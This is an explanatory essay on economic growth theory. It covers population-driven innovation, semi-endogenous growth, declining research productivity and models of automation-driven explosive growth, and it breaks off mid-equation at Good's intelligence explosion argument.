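Song China (960–1279) is the obvious difficulty. It had printed books, paper money, gunpowder weapons and an iron industry that burned coal. In Kremer's regional figures, China's population grew 0.46% a year between 1000 and 1100, from 66 million to 105 million. That is about three times the rate his slope implies for the whole world at that time. No industrial revolution followed. The Mongol conquest then reduced the population from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300.

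The conquest can explain a delay but not much more. By 1600, China had 160 million people, well above the Song peak. In 1800 it had 330 million, compared with 180 million in Europe and 190 million in India, yet the Industrial Revolution had begun in Britain.

The Malthusian half of the model fits China fairly well. Galor and Weil note that sophisticated Chinese farming gave high yields per acre without lifting people above subsistence, so better technology led to a larger population. The other half, in which more people produce faster progress, fits less well. Kremer replies that it applies to everyone who can learn from one another, not to each country separately. Belgium is richer than what was then Zaire, despite having fewer people, because it is better at using technology from all over the world. If ideas eventually spread across Europe and Asia, Chinese inventions helped Britain too.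 This is a fair reply, but it means the feedback loop can't explain why one country industrialised before another, and comparisons between connected countries can't really test it.

Kremer also allows for the possibility that people in poor countries invent less. In that case, adding people creates more potential inventors but makes each of them poorer. With land's share at one third, extra people slow progress only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. For example, a larger population would slow progress if doubling someone's income made them ten times as inventive. Kremer adds that over long periods population grows because technology has improved, so population growth doesn't have to make people poorer.

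In Romer's model, unlike Kremer's, growth depends on human capital, meaning education and skills, and a large population is not sufficient. He concludes that China or India would gain more from trading with countries that have a lot of human capital than from their own size. If he is right, population predicted growth before 1800 only to the extent that the number of skilled people rose with it.

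The Black Death is a less serious problem for Kremer's model than it first seems. Europe's population fell from 79 million in 1300 to 60 million in 1400, and wages rose because the survivors had more land each, as the Malthusian assumption implies. With about a quarter fewer people, Europe should also have produced fewer ideas, but the following century brought the printing press and ocean voyages. World population fell by only about 3%, though, so if ideas spread widely, Kremer's equation implies almost no slowdown. A few famous inventions are also a poor measure of total innovation. Europe's population took until about 1500 to recover, which shows that the adjustment to subsistence was slow.

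### Other explanations of the Industrial Revolution

Many historians and economists emphasise institutions, such as laws that let inventors profit from their work. Jones combined this idea with the population loop. In his simulation, the world produced 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the 20th century as in the period after 25,000 BCE. He attributes a factor of 108 to the larger population, 4 to earlier discoveries making later ones easier, and 245 to better rewards for inventors. Without the 20th-century improvement in rewards, the simulated Industrial Revolution would have come more than 300 years later. Jones suggests that ancient Rome and medieval China may have declined after periods of progress because they lost institutions that had encouraged invention.

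Jones inferred the factor of 245 from the model instead of measuring laws or patents. He calculated what share of output must have gone to inventors for the model to match world population, so the number also reflects anything else that the model leaves out. The share comes out at zero in the 17th century, 0.9% in the 18th and 0.4% in the 19th, and Jones assumed 5% for the 20th. It seems unlikely that rewards for invention halved in the 19th century, when railways and electric light were introduced. When Jones ran the model with constant rewards and no other shocks, it still produced thousands of years of slow growth followed by a sharp rise, although it made population too large throughout.

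Galor and Weil give education the central role. When technology changes slowly, children can learn what they need by watching their parents. When it changes quickly, that knowledge goes out of date and schooling becomes more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them more. Educated people then improve technology faster, which raises the value of schooling further. In England and Wales, people born in 1801–1805 had 2.3 years of schooling on average, and those born around 1900 had 9.1. Most of that increase came after industrialisation had begun, so education helps explain the later rise in incomes more than its start. Galor and Weil's model is only partly a rival to Kremer's account, because in it population growth slowly speeds up technology until parents find education worth paying for.

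The economic historians Joel Mokyr and Robert Allen offer two other explanations. Mokyr stresses a culture of invention, in which European scholars and craftsmen shared useful knowledge and came to believe that it could improve the world. Allen argues that because British wages were high and coal was cheap, machines that replaced workers with fuel were profitable in Britain but would have lost money elsewhere. Both accounts explain why industrialisation began where it did better than the loop does, but they explain less well why the world's population grew faster in 1500 than in 10,000 BCE.

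Existing ideas might also speed up the discovery of new ones, regardless of population size. Kremer shows that this could produce the same long-run curve, but only if each doubling of technology made technology grow eight times as fast. He rejects this version because technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War and its growth rate did not rise.

Kremer accepts that a particular series of events might explain the record equally well, but sees no reason to prefer that explanation to a simple model that follows from the economics of ideas. He also concedes that people may have become more inventive around 1800, for social reasons or because related discoveries came together, and his regression shows a break then if the data stop in 1960. The two accounts could both be true, with a large, connected population making rapid progress possible and institutions, culture or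 cheap coal determining when and where it started.

Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to institutional explanations, but they think the loop remains persuasive even if it describes economic history badly, because increasing returns follow from the nature of ideas. That logic does hold without the history, but the expected size of the effect depends on what caused the past acceleration. If better institutions caused most of it, as in Jones's simulation, then adding more inventors would speed up growth by much less than the historical record suggests.

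## Why did growth in the richest countries stop accelerating?

A chart in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* shows American income per person following a 2% growth trend from 1880 onward. Income rose about 16-fold in 140 years, but growth didn't accelerate, even as Americans adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet. This is puzzling because if people produce ideas, and ideas let economies support more people, growth should have kept rising through the 20th century.

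Electricity and computers are what economists call general-purpose technologies, which almost every industry can use. Growth did not accelerate as they spread, but *A.I. and Our Economic Future* suggests that they may have kept it from slowing down. For example, if electricity raised output by 50% over fifty years, it added about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth, so growth of 2% would have been 1.2% without it. Nobody can observe an America that never had electricity, so we can't tell from the steady trend whether such inventions did little for growth or made up for the fading effects of earlier ones.

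Productivity growth has slowed. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) uses data in which American total factor productivity grew by about 2.5% a year in the late 1940s and by about 1% sixty years later. World output and population have also grown more slowly since the early 1970s. We therefore need to explain both why growth stopped accelerating in the richest countries and why it has weakened since.

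### Richer families had fewer children

For most of history, a society that could produce more food soon had more people. The demographic transition ended this. As countries developed, death rates fell and population grew quickly. Later, parents began to have fewer children, and population growth slowed. Davidson dates the transition to about 1880, around the time frontier growth stopped accelerating. Many poorer countries went through it much later, so world population growth didn't peak until the 1960s.

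A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) cites United Nations figures of 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and in high-income countries as a group, 1.4 in Japan, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

After the transition, extra output still paid for machines and research, but it no longer led to more people, so labour stopped being accumulable. Davidson argues that machines and technology alone don't have increasing returns, and that growth therefore settled at a steady rate.

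The timing of the fall in birth rates fits, but it is only one event, and schooling and industry were changing in the same decades. The number of researchers also kept growing quickly long after birth rates fell, as rich countries educated more people and spent more on research. An explanation of steady growth has to account for those extra researchers.

### Steady growth needs more and more researchers

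Charles Jones proposed such an explanation in 1995. Economists call it semi-endogenous growth, and its main equation is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the yearly addition to technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well people can do research in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.75, some of them duplicate each other's work, and twice as many make only 1.7 times as much progress. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

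growth of A = δ · L^λ / A^β

This rate is constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and the second at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of L = r · growth of L

where r is the returns to research, the percentage rise in technology from a 1% rise in cumulative research input.

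If r is 0.32 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, TFP grows by about 1.3% a year. Income per person grows faster, because a richer economy also buys more machines. When capital keeps pace with output, income per person grows at the TFP rate divided by 1−α. If α is one third, income per person grows by 1.9% a year, very close to the American trend.

If λ is 1 and the number of researchers stops growing, TFP growth halves within 25 years and falls to a quarter of its original rate within 75. Doubling the number of researchers once would double TFP growth at first, but the effect would fade as ideas got harder to find, leaving technology about 25% higher than otherwise. A one-time increase in researchers therefore raises the level of output, but output keeps growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing too.

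We can use the same numbers to show how the demographic transition could break the loop. Suppose output doubles. Before the transition, the numbers of machines, workers and researchers all double as a result. The extra machines and workers double output again, and the extra research adds 25%, so output grows 2.5-fold. Since 2.5 is more than 2, each round is larger than the last and growth accelerates. After the transition, if the number of workers stays fixed, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%. Even if research effort also doubles, output grows only about 1.6-fold, so each round is smaller than the last.

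This calculation leaves out land, which can't be doubled. If land's share of income had been one third, the increase before the transition would have been just under 2 instead of 2.5, and growth wouldn't have accelerated. So either land's share was smaller, as Kremer thought likely, or research had higher returns then than it does now.

The model also doesn't explain why the number of researchers would grow by 4% a year for decades. That is much faster than population growth, so the share of people doing research would have to keep rising. If the population and the number of researchers both grew by 1% a year, steady TFP growth would be 0.3% a year and income per person would grow by about 0.5%. Steady 2% growth in income per person may therefore depend on a rise in the share of people doing research, which can't continue forever.

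### How much harder have ideas become to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020), is the best-known attempt to measure this. They define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculate by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. If an industry spends $10 billion and the wage is $100,000, it has 100,000 effective researchers, even if half the money went on equipment. This method also partly adjusts for talent, because less able researchers should earn less and so add less to the total.

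For the whole economy, progress is TFP growth and research spending is investment in intellectual property. For computer chips, progress is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, and research spending is the amount spent by about 40 chip companies and their equipment suppliers. For crops, progress is growth in yield per acre. For drugs, it is the number of new drugs American regulators approve. For disease, it is the years of life saved by falling death rates, and the number of published clinical trials is a proxy for research effort.

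| Area | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 times | 41 times | 3.4 |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | 18 times | 18 times | 0.2 |
| Corn (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23 times | 52 times | 7.2 |
| Soybeans (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23 times | 19 times | 6.3 |
| Wheat (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6 times | 12 times | 6.8 |
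| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 times | 5 times | not calculated |
| Breast cancer (trials) | 1975–2006 | 16 times | 23 times | not calculated |
| Heart disease (trials) | 1968–2011 | 24 times | 25 times | not calculated |

American research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. TFP growth fell by less than half over the period. Most of the 41-fold decline in research productivity therefore comes from the rise in research effort.

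The decline in research productivity had exceptions. Research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3% a year if the research counted includes work on pesticides and other crop protection. Cancer research became more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s. After that, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one by 2006.

The last two columns give very different pictures of chips. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year, but transistor counts grew by 35% a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by only 1.5%, so β is 3.4. With λ at 1, r is 5 for chips and 0.29 for the economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies expanded chip research quickly, not because chip ideas were especially hard to find.

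The estimate of r for the whole economy doesn't depend much on how well people can do research in parallel. Jones reports that β is about 3 if λ is 1 and about 2 if λ is 0.75, and treats r as about one third in both cases, which is close to the 0.32 in the example above.

### Does this measure research properly?

For Moore's law, the estimated fall in research productivity depends on whose spending is counted. Using patents to separate chip research from companies' other work reduces the estimate from 18-fold to 8-fold, while a broader count raises it to 26-fold. Counting only Intel gives 347-fold. One question, raised on the blog Nintil, is whether ideas got harder to find or some companies, such as Intel, got worse at finding them. But Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so the 347-fold figure mostly reflects its growth from a very small company into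 a very large one. It is a poor guide to the industry, for which even the lowest estimate is a large decline.

Early research is harder to count. Jones and colleagues point out that formal research spending captures only part of innovation, and that the data are usually missing before the Second World War. If mechanics and farmers once did work that laboratories do now, the 23-fold rise in research effort partly reflects a shift from uncounted to counted work. The figure for the whole economy also includes spending on books, music and films, which nobody expects to raise productivity much.

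Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to dividing each year's productivity growth by the same year's research, because research may take many years to raise productivity and the knowledge it produces can lose its value. The delay alone changes little. If research grows by 4.3% a year and takes 20 years to have an effect, the relevant research effort is 57% lower at both the start and the end of the period, so it still rises 23-fold. The loss of value is a more serious problem. When pests adapt to a pesticide, for example, farmers need new research just to keep their yields from falling, and the calculation treats that research as having produced nothing.

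TFP is also a poor measure of ideas over short periods. American TFP was slightly lower in 1982 than in 1973, although technology hadn't gone backwards. And companies may do some research only to protect their market position, which would lower measured research productivity even if useful ideas were as easy to find as before.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions measuring research progress in percentages. Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add far more transistors than the first. It is not surprising that this takes 25 times as many researchers. Bloom and colleagues accept that their question is whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for forecasting growth rates, but needing more researchers to sustain exponential growth doesn't show that scientists are accomplishing less.

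These objections can't fully explain away a 23-fold rise in research. But they make r uncertain, and they leave open how much of the decline comes from ideas becoming harder to find and how much from the way companies and governments organise research.

### Could more research still raise growth permanently?

In fully endogenous growth models, such as Romer's, β is zero. A constant number of researchers then produces a constant growth rate, and adding researchers raises that rate permanently. If this were true of the whole American economy, a 23-fold rise in research should have made TFP growth 23 times as fast.

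In the late 1990s, several economists, including Peter Howitt and Alwyn Young, suggested a way to save the theory. A larger economy makes more kinds of products, so its researchers have more products to improve. If the number of researchers and the number of products both rise 23-fold, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate, even if ideas for improving it haven't become harder to find.

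This is why Bloom and colleagues also studied individual products. The number of researchers working on corn or chips rose, but progress did not speed up in proportion. They found the same pattern in publicly traded American companies, where research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms sampled and stayed roughly constant in fewer than 5%. The product studies are better evidence, because the company study measured progress by growth in sales, staff or market value, which can change for many reasons unrelated to new ideas.

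One remaining gap is that improving existing products could be getting harder while inventing new kinds stays as easy as ever, if the number of people inventing new kinds hasn't grown. Bloom and colleagues know of no growth model in which this happens while the population grows. It would also be strange for companies to put all their extra researchers on improving existing products if the returns to that work were falling.

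### A constant amount each year

In *Additive Growth* (2022) and later work with Callum Jones and David López-Salido, Thomas Philippon argues that total factor productivity (TFP) normally grows by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage as is often assumed. If American TFP was 1 in 1947 and rose by 0.025 each year, its growth rate would have been 2.5% at first, 1.25% after 40 years, when TFP reached 2, and 1% after 60 years, when it reached 2.5.

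The three economists tested this by fitting an exponential model and an additive model, in which growth adds a constant amount each year, to data from 1947 to 1983 and extending both to 2019. The exponential forecast was far too high, while the additive forecast was close to what happened. In a longer comparison, they gave the additive model a 10% probability in 1890 and updated that probability according to how well each model had forecast TFP ten years ahead. The results were inconclusive until the 1960s, but by the end of the data the probability was close to 100%. Across 23 countries, forecast errors were 30% to 60% higher for the exponential model. The exponential model did better in Ireland, where multinational companies distort GDP, and the evidence for China was ambiguous.

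On this reading, productivity grows by a constant amount, which is a smaller percentage of a larger total, so the slowdown since the 1970s needs no special explanation. This is compatible with the steady 2%, because an average over 150 years can combine slow growth before 1930, fast growth in the middle of the century and slower growth since. Income per person also depends on how many people work and how much capital they have, so it can grow steadily for a time while productivity growth slows.

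The additive model is consistent with a fall in research productivity. If research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and the yearly addition to TFP has stayed the same, each effective researcher now adds about a twenty-third as much, even in absolute terms. The objection about percentages is therefore strong for chips but weak for the economy as a whole. The additive model describes how TFP grew but doesn't explain why, and it is compatible with semi-endogenous growth in which more research roughly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reject models in which the yearly additions grow slowly.

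Growth occasionally accelerates even in the additive model. Philippon finds that the yearly addition to TFP stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In the American data, with TFP in 1890 set to 1, the yearly addition rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950. The model doesn't predict these steps, so we can't use it to forecast whether another is coming. Without another step, percentage growth falls towards zero, although incomes keep rising.

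### Growth without AI

The usual baseline forecast is growth of 2% a year, which 150 years of data support. But if semi-endogenous growth theory is right, that forecast is probably too high for the long run. If researcher growth fell from 4% a year to 1%, with r at 0.32 and λ at 1, TFP growth would fall from 1.3% to 0.8% after 25 years and 0.6% after 50, eventually approaching 0.3%. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible this century for this reason.

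If population growth reaches zero and the number of researchers stays constant, incomes can still rise without limit, though more and more slowly. If the population keeps shrinking, Jones finds that they can't. The flow of new ideas dries up, and income per person approaches a ceiling while the number of people falls towards zero. He calls this the Empty Planet result. In a simple version where everyone can have ideas and there is no capital, technology ends up at

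final A = A0 · (1 + β·g / (λ·n))^(1/β)

where A0 is today's technology, g is its current growth rate and n is the rate at which the population shrinks. If both rates are 1%, λ is 1 and β is 3, the expression in brackets is 4, and its cube root is about 1.6. Technology, and income per person with it, therefore never rises more than about 60% above today's level. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, the limit is about 90% above today's level. Growth in the first case falls from 1% a year to about 0.3% after 50 years.

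Income per person also levels off in the fully endogenous growth model, where β is zero. With the same two rates, it levels off at about 2.7 times today's. A constant population could sustain exponential growth forever in that model, but when the population shrinks, the growth rate falls with it.

These are illustrations, not forecasts, because world population is still growing and birth rates could recover. Jones notes that groups with large families could make up a growing share of the population. The number of researchers can also grow while the population falls, as more countries reach the frontier and those already there move more workers into research. These changes could postpone the slowdown for decades, but the share of people who do research can't rise above 100%.

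## What happens if machines can replace workers?

Since the demographic transition, richer economies have been able to add more machines but not more workers. If machines could do everything workers do, an economy could enlarge its workforce by investing. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any human job for less than a person costs. Total labour would then be the number of people plus the number of robots, so more output could again lead to more labour, this time by paying for robots rather than by supporting more children.

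Such machines could presumably do research too, but it is simplest to start with robots that only produce goods and services, while people continue to do the research.

### Why investment alone runs out

Suppose an economy has capital worth three years of output (a capital-output ratio of 3). Each year it invests 25% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out. Investment adds 8.3% (25% ÷ 3) to the capital stock each year, so after wear the stock grows by 3.3%.

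If the number of workers and the technology stay fixed, and capital's share of income is one third, output grows only a third as fast as capital, so the capital-output ratio rises. When the ratio reaches 5, each year's investment only replaces the capital that wears out, and growth stops. By then the economy has 2.2 times as much capital as before but only 29% more output. Even if the economy invested half of its output, output would level off at 1.8 times its original level.

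Now suppose machines can do the work as well. Some of the capital serves as equipment and the rest serves as labour, so doubling the capital doubles both, and output doubles too. Once human work is negligible next to the work of machines, the production function becomes

Y = A · K

Here A is output per unit of capital, or one divided by the capital-output ratio. Trammell and Korinek read it as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Growth is then

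growth rate = savings rate / capital-output ratio − depreciation

With 25% savings, 5% depreciation and a ratio of 3, the economy grows by 3.3% a year. Capital grew at this rate before, but now output grows just as fast and the growth doesn't fade. With a ratio of 0.5, the same savings produce growth of 25/0.5 − 5, or 45% a year, and output doubles in less than two years.

Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth, which also depends on how cheaply and quickly machines can build more machines. At these savings and depreciation rates, growth reaches 30% only if the ratio is about 0.7 or lower.

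Automation can begin while robots are still expensive. In Trammell and Korinek's model, robots are worth building once capital per worker exceeds α/(1−α) times the cost of a robot that replaces one worker. With α at one third, that is half the robot's cost. Erdil and Besiroglu put American capital at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $420,000 per worker. By this rule, a robot that could fully replace a worker would already be worth building at a cost of up to about $850,000. The limit rises as workers become more productive and better paid, so Trammell and Korinek expect firms to automate all work eventually if machines can do it at all, however much the machines cost.

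### How quickly could machines copy themselves?

One way to estimate how fast the economy could grow is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a $100,000 humanoid robot earns back twice its price each year, so a robot population that paid for its own growth could double within months. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculates a payback time of six weeks for a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour.

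Both calculations use today's wages, which would tend to fall as robots multiplied. They also leave out the factories, power stations and mines that a growing robot population would need. Duckweed can double its mass in under two days, which shows that fast copying is physically possible, but making more robots would also require building up industries such as steel.

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), therefore also does a calculation for the whole economy. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Making machinery takes steel, for example, and making steel takes ore, coal and electricity. Binder adds data on the equipment that each of 398 sectors needs and how fast it wears out, then finds the fastest rate at which all the sectors can grow together if the economy reinvests everything. The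 calculation assumes that technology stays the same, apart from the robots and AI that replace workers.

The table gives the resulting doubling times in months. Each row adds a cost to those above it.

| Cost added | Factories used as now | Staffed around the clock | Running every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
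| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Consumption makes the largest difference. An economy with a capital-output ratio of 3 would grow by 28% a year instead of 3.3% if it reinvested everything, so much of the fast growth Binder finds comes from saving far more than people do now. The rest comes from concentrating on industries that make capital goods. Construction and machinery rise from 6% of output today to 37%, while robots and data centres together make up only 2%. If robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing, the 15 months in the second row would rise to about 25. With every cost included and factories used as they are now, output doubles in three years, or grows by about 26% a year, which is just below the threshold for explosive growth.

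An economy couldn't reach these speeds immediately. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that the United States makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to switch at once. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double, and that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, however, assumes producers can use cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best methods from any period since 1947, which shortens the fastest doublings to between four and eight months.

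Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that advanced chips could be a bottleneck, because chip production is complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, but conceded that the tables might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger sector. This is a weakness, because an input that makes up a tiny share of costs can still stop production if nobody can make more of it quickly.

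Real robots are a long way from reproducing themselves. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Five more years at that pace would bring annual production to about 16 million. But people still build the robots, so this is rapid growth of an ordinary industry. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) describes a threshold, much like the one for an epidemic, at which robots build enough robots to replace those that wear out. Below it, their numbers depend on factories that people run. Above it, their numbers can sustain themselves, though shortages may still make them level off.

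Binder's figures also measure physical output, not gross world product (GWP). If the economy makes twice as many machines and each sells for half as much, their total value at current prices doesn't change. Statisticians correct for falling prices, but they give goods less weight as their prices fall, so GWP may not double every year even if physical output does. Trammell and Korinek describe a related case in which machines replace workers only in making machines, while people still help produce everything consumers buy. If capital grows by 45% a year and its share in producing consumer goods is one third, consumption grows by only 15% a year.

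### When technology improves too

If A rises, so does the growth rate, because each machine can build more machines per year. Suppose human researchers keep raising A by 1.3% a year, roughly the rate of American productivity growth in the last section's example. An automated economy that starts with a ratio of 3 would grow at an annual rate of 4.6% in the first year, 16% after 65 years and 30% after about 108 years.

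The acceleration could be faster because companies would have more reason to improve machines. Trammell and Korinek explain that research now tends to make workers more productive because labour is the scarce input. If machines could do the work, improving them would be more profitable. Higher returns might lead people to save less, but Trammell and Korinek find that, under standard assumptions about savers, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration.

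If productivity (A) rises at a constant rate, growth never reaches infinity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which it does, even though nobody does research. Firms accumulate data, which never wear out, and use them to automate more tasks. Productivity then rises as a power of output, which makes growth hyperbolic. Without investment in capital, however, growth in the model dies out.

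Land changes the outcome, because robots can't make more of it. In Trammell and Korinek's version, the long-run growth rate is

growth rate = growth of TFP / (1 − income share of accumulable inputs)

Today, capital is the only input that can be accumulated, and total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 1.3% a year produces economic growth of about 2%. If machines did all the work and land received 5% of income, inputs that can be accumulated would receive the other 95%, and the economy would grow by 26% a year. This would technically be exponential growth, since the rate would level off, but it would be more than ten times as fast as today's.

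The formula doesn't show how long growth takes to reach its long-run rate. With 25% savings, 5% depreciation and an initial ratio of 3, growth starts at about 4.5% and takes roughly 65 years to reach 11%. With an initial ratio of 0.5, growth starts at 44% and slowly falls towards 26%. For the next few decades, the cost of machines affects growth much more than land's share of income does.

Workers' share of total income falls towards zero in these models because the number of machines keeps growing while the number of people does not. Wages could rise or fall. If people remain even slightly different from machines, abundant machines can make their work more valuable, much as immigrants with different skills can raise the total earnings of existing workers. But better robots also draw investment away from the equipment that people use. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, where α is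 one third, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots.

### Three routes to 30% growth

Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments that AI able to replace workers could cause explosive growth: increasing returns, a fast-growing AI workforce and a one-off jump in output.

The argument from increasing returns brings technology into the loop. Suppose that a 1% rise in all physical inputs raises output by q%. If an economy can copy every factory and everyone in it, q is 1. If something such as land is scarce, q is lower. Growth is hyperbolic when

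q + r > 1

where r is the returns to research. With r at 0.32, the estimate for the American economy, q only has to be above 0.68. A land share of 5% would leave it at 0.95, so quite severe scarcity wouldn't prevent acceleration. However, output pays for research directly in this model, with no need for human researchers, so the argument assumes that machines can do research as well as production.

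The argument from a growing AI workforce needs no technological progress. AI systems and people together supply labour, which has an exponent of 0.7 in the production function, and the economy invests in both AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 · s^(10/7)

where s is the savings rate. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing to match a human brain costs about $15,000, in which case saving 20% of output is enough. Western countries have saved that much in the past.

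This estimate could easily be too low. It assumes that the brain performs 10^15 calculations per second. At 10^16, which is also within the plausible range, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would make up for a tenfold error in a little over eight years. Their figure also excludes robot bodies. If every AI worker needed a $30,000 robot, the required savings rate would be 43%, and with a $100,000 robot it would be 83%. Many jobs don't need a body, though, and a robot that works day and night could replace several people.

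Their third argument, the one-off jump, needs only a rapid burst of automation. Suppose machines take over 90% of tasks, with almost unlimited capacity to do them, and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. At this elasticity, production behaves like a series of steps, each adding a delay. Automation removes nine tenths of the delays, and moving all workers to the remaining tasks puts ten times as many on each, which cuts each remaining delay to a tenth. Even if tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the extra workers on each remaining task would raise output tenfold.

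A 100-fold rise is explosive if it takes less than about 17 years, but over fifty years it is growth of less than 10% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, partly because the supply of machines would be limited. They estimate that all the world's computers in 2023, when they wrote, could have run at most 100 million AI workers. After weighing nine counterarguments, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but advise against much confidence in that figure.

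### Davidson's estimate and Benjamin Jones's review

In his 2021 report, Davidson concludes that there is a more than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100. He multiplies a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-third chance that it then causes explosive growth. Elsewhere in the report, he puts the overall probability at about 30%. The two figures are compatible because 10% is a minimum, but people who quote only one give very different impressions of his view depending on which they choose.

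Davidson bases the chance of AI arriving partly on estimates for 2080, which range from 15% in his own study of historical precedents to 70% in a colleague's study of computing power. Multiplying these by a one-third chance of explosive growth if AI arrives gives 5% to 23%. All of these estimates date from 2021 or earlier. The main calculations in this debate are also not fully independent. Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, published Davidson's report, helped to fund Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, and now employs Binder.

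Davidson argues that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise shouldn't be dismissed. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, the economist Benjamin Jones considers 30% growth very unlikely and rejects this comparison because the ratio depends on which ancient growth rate one chooses. If growth was once zero, it has risen by an infinite factor, which would make any future rate seem possible. History shows more reliably that growth can rise by 3 percentage points. Davidson accepts that the ratio is sensitive to this choice but replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%. His reply is a good reason not to rule out 30% growth, but it provides little evidence that growth will get that high.

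Benjamin Jones's more important objection is to Y = A·K itself. Building more machines may not produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but doubling the number of cars doesn't get anyone to work faster and might cause more traffic. For that, someone has to invent a faster way to travel and build the infrastructure for it. The same is true of mending a broken bone or eating a good meal. Airlines and pilots would also resist technologies that made their planes and skills worthless.

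Davidson answered that the world could become much richer without new kinds of goods. Average income is about $10,000 a year, while some people spend more than $1 million. If everyone spent that much, world output would be 100 times as large, and reaching that level in 18 years would take growth of about 30% a year. Expert AI systems could also provide medical advice, teaching and business consulting without new infrastructure.

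Benjamin Jones replied that this is mostly catch-up growth. Poor countries often fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would solve those problems. Davidson thought AI could at least supply missing skills, since highly skilled people who move to poor countries still tend to earn good salaries there. Skills probably explain part of the gap, but a hundredfold rise in average income would also require removing most of the other obstacles.

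They also disagreed about how much AI services could add if other work didn't improve. Benjamin Jones calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by 50%. Davidson, who used an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two thirds, got a fourfold increase. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives an eightfold increase with the same elasticity, because it also moves the displaced workers into the remaining tasks. Spread over ten years, these increases amount to growth of 4%, 15% and 23% a year, so even the largest would have to take less than ten years to count as explosive growth.

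By the end of the exchange, they were closer on how long such growth might last. Benjamin Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a sustained period, and Davidson agreed that it becomes less likely the longer it has to continue. Davidson added that output could grow at that rate for longer if it included what AIs and robots consume as well as what people consume. Standard GDP already counts investment in new machines, so an economy that mostly built robots and factories could record explosive growth while people's consumption rose much more slowly.

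## What happens if machines can also do research?

Machines that did both research and ordinary work would improve the technology they run on. In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good published the classic argument about where this leads. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

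Progress doesn't necessarily speed up when each machine can design a better one, because the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and each later improvement is half the percentage of the one before. Every machine still designs a better one, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that this kind of feedback already exists, since better chips power the tools that engineers use to design the next chips.

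Good's process can be written as a single equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

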